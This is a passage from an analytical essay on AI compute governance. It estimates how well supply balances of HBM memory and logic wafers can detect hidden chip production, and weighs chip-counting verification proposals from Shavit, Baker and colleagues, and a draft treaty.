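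- **Market size.** If the HBM market that quarter was $5.7 billion instead of $7.5 billion, the unattributed share was only 15 percent. An error of that size is possible, since the same method gave two totals about $6 billion apart for the second quarter of 2026.
- **Timing.** Epoch AI's model may date some HBM use too late. If the designers took about $730 million of memory in the fourth quarter that the model places in the first, the unattributed share was 26 percent in both quarters and the fall disappears.
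- **Earlier quarters.** The four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of supply throughout 2024, so about a third was unattributed even before the December rush. The gap grew in dollars in the fourth quarter, but hardly at all as a share.

The stockpile was real, since a teardown later found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's 910C. But the balance supported an explanation that analysts already had from other evidence. From the balance alone, they could not have identified the buyer or distinguished a secret producer from smaller designers, stocks held by suppliers or a mistake in the estimates.

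This method can detect only large producers unless the supply figures are very accurate. A 5 percent error in the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 is $1.75 billion, which at the same prices would buy memory for 0.9 to 1.1 million 910Cs. That is more Ascends than Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year. The method could detect a producer of 100,000 910Cs only if the combined error in supply and known use were below about half a percent.

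Logic wafers are even less useful for this purpose. Huawei's purchases from TSMC through Sophgo came to roughly $500 million, equal to about 1.2 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. The four American designers used only about 7 percent of the world's supply of such wafers that year, so an order of this size would not have stood out among orders for phone and computer chips. Epoch AI's balance also doesn't cover the 7-nanometre node, which Sophgo's wafers used.

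### What verification proposals ask for

Shavit's system needs a production count because inspectors would check only a sample of chips, and they can't sample chips they don't know exist. Each chip would log its activity, and inspectors would examine the sampled chips' logs for signs of a banned training run. For an owner with 100,000 chips, checking 60 a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that needed about 4,000 H100s for a year.

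He thinks counting the world's cutting-edge AI chips "may be relatively straightforward" if inspectors monitor production lines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Packaging was less concentrated, so he proposes secure transport between sites and a chain of custody. If wafers or dies went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The chain would end in a directory of chip owners, which inspectors would check using the same random samples.

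Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia alone will have made more than 12 million accelerators in 2025 and 2026, if the estimates above are right.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of chips and making sure there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, and a production count would help with this. They also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering, which could uncover hidden chips without an exact count. They warn that small violations can be hard to distinguish from statistical noise, and that a cheater could combine several.

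*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and new training methods could let many small sites work together. The draft treaty would start monitoring at the factories that make logic chips and HBM, then follow new chips through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until they are installed in a declared cluster.

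Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to a chip balance. They trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, and they use that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

That bound depends on the accuracy of the production total. If the true total were 5 percent higher, another million chips would be unaccounted for and the bound would double, while if it were 5 percent lower, almost none would be missing. A million chips is also far more than the hidden facilities considered in their analysis would hold, which is 100,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. The bound is therefore useful for ruling out an enormous secret cluster, but of little use for ruling out one of the sizes they consider.

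### Is production the easiest point to check?

The argument for checking production is that a few companies make nearly all the parts. According to the draft treaty, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and perhaps only two or three factories support the 5-nanometre process behind most AI chips. Inspectors could count new accelerators at those factories before owners spread them across thousands of buildings. The argument is strong for Nvidia's future output, because hiding many accelerators would require help from several companies that already keep detailed records.

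It is weaker for China. The draft acknowledges China's emerging supply chain but still describes monitoring as feasible. Epoch AI names three Chinese memory makers besides CXMT that could have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030: XMC, JHICC and Swaysure. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. A 1 percent error would then be 120,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than the number in a data centre that the draft describes as hard to hide.

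Inspectors could also overlook some of these chips. The draft suggests identifying AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, which Nvidia's LPUs and probably half of Huawei's 2026 output lack.

Past production is the harder problem, because a factory count can't include chips that left before the count began. If inspectors start with an estimate of 20.2 million existing chips that is 5 percent too low, their records will be missing about a million chips. Even if they count every new chip perfectly, the same million or so will still be missing when the total reaches 40 million, though they will be a smaller share of it.

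Shavit expects old, unmonitored chips to matter less as newer ones improve. The draft treaty argues instead that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a million hidden chips could do two years from now what would take nine million today. The draft would restrict AI research partly to prevent this. Without such restrictions, its argument is stronger for any fixed level of dangerous capability, while Shavit's applies better to keeping up with the frontier.

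The draft would use a census to account for past production. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the threshold, move them into declared facilities and register the chips. Inspectors would accompany the process, and intelligence agencies would search for anything left out. But the production figure is supposed to check the register, so it can't come from the register. For chips made before the factory count began, inspectors would have to use surviving sales and production records and estimate the rest.
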